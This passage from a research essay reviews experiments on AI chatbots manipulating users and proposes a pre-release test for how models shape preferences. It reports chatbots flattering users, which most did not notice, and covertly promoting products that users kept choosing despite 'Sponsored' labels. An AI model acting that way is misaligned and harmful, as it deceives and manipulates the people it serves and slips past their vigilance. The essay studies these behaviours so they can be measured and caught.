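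The dog's task was easier than DISARM's because the chatbot followed a script with five kinds of manipulation, and the detector's instructions described the same five in similar terms. Most people in the study didn't notice the manipulation, and 80% never flagged a manipulative reply. They flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time, yet it produced the highest compliance, at 77%. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on users' vigilance, because sycophancy is also the form of influence that ordinary use most readily produces.

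An experiment on shopping gives more reason for caution. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. People chose a promoted book 61.2% of the time when the promotion was secret and 55.5% of the time when the researchers warned them in advance and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored", a difference that was not statistically significant. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone which books the chatbot had promoted and let them exchange their book for a dollar. Most of those who had earlier chosen to keep their book still kept it.

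A label may have little effect once a chatbot has made someone want a book, since knowing why she wants it doesn't make the book less appealing. The other warnings dealt mainly with arguments and advice, which people can discount once they distrust the source. If this explanation is right, warnings will protect beliefs better than preferences. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether it is.

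### Testing a model before release

Developers already test some models for manipulation before releasing them. Google included results from its harmful-manipulation experiments in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, for example. A test aimed specifically at inference-time preference shaping would have to vary the things that are supposed to make it possible:

| What the test varies | Possible versions | What a difference in influence would suggest |
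|---|---|---|
| Length of context | A few messages, or months of conversation | The model uses the user's history |
| Memory between sessions | On, off, or without the model's own past replies | The influence depends on a record |
| Reasoning | Off, on, or preserved between turns | Planning contributes |
| The user's traits | Stated, left for the model to infer, or stated falsely | The model tailors its strategy to the person |
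| Aim | None, a task that goes better if the user changes, or an explicit goal | The aim comes from the task or the operator |

Giving the model false traits for a user would be an especially informative test. If it influenced people just as much when its notes described someone else, it could hardly be relying on an understanding of the individual.

Existing tests cover parts of this table. Akbulut and colleagues varied the model's instructions and measured effects on real people, but only in single conversations, and left highly personalized techniques and companionship to future work. MIST and PersistBench vary memory but measure only what models write. MindGames compared stated traits with traits the model had to discover, but only over a few messages. Zaman and colleagues had no human participants, but found that tests that vary only one factor will often miss the one that matters most.

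Varying everything at once takes a lot of people. Suppose researchers want to detect a 2-point effect on a 100-point scale, and people's changes have a standard deviation of 23 points, roughly what Smith and colleagues observed. By the usual formula, they need

$$n = \frac{15.7 \times 23^2}{2^2} \approx 2{,}080$$

people in each of two groups, or about 4,150 in all. The same 4,150 people can serve to test context, memory, reasoning and traits together, with about 260 in each of the 16 combinations of two versions each. But finding out whether two factors reinforce each other, for instance whether reasoning matters more when the model has memory, takes four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

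Simulated users could reduce the cost by showing which combinations make a model attempt influence, so researchers need to test only those on people. They can't show whether a real person's preferences would change, or whether the change would last. Finding that out takes months, and a developer is unlikely to delay a release for so long. With users' consent, it could instead continue the test after release by turning memory off for a random group and comparing how both groups' preferences had changed six months later.
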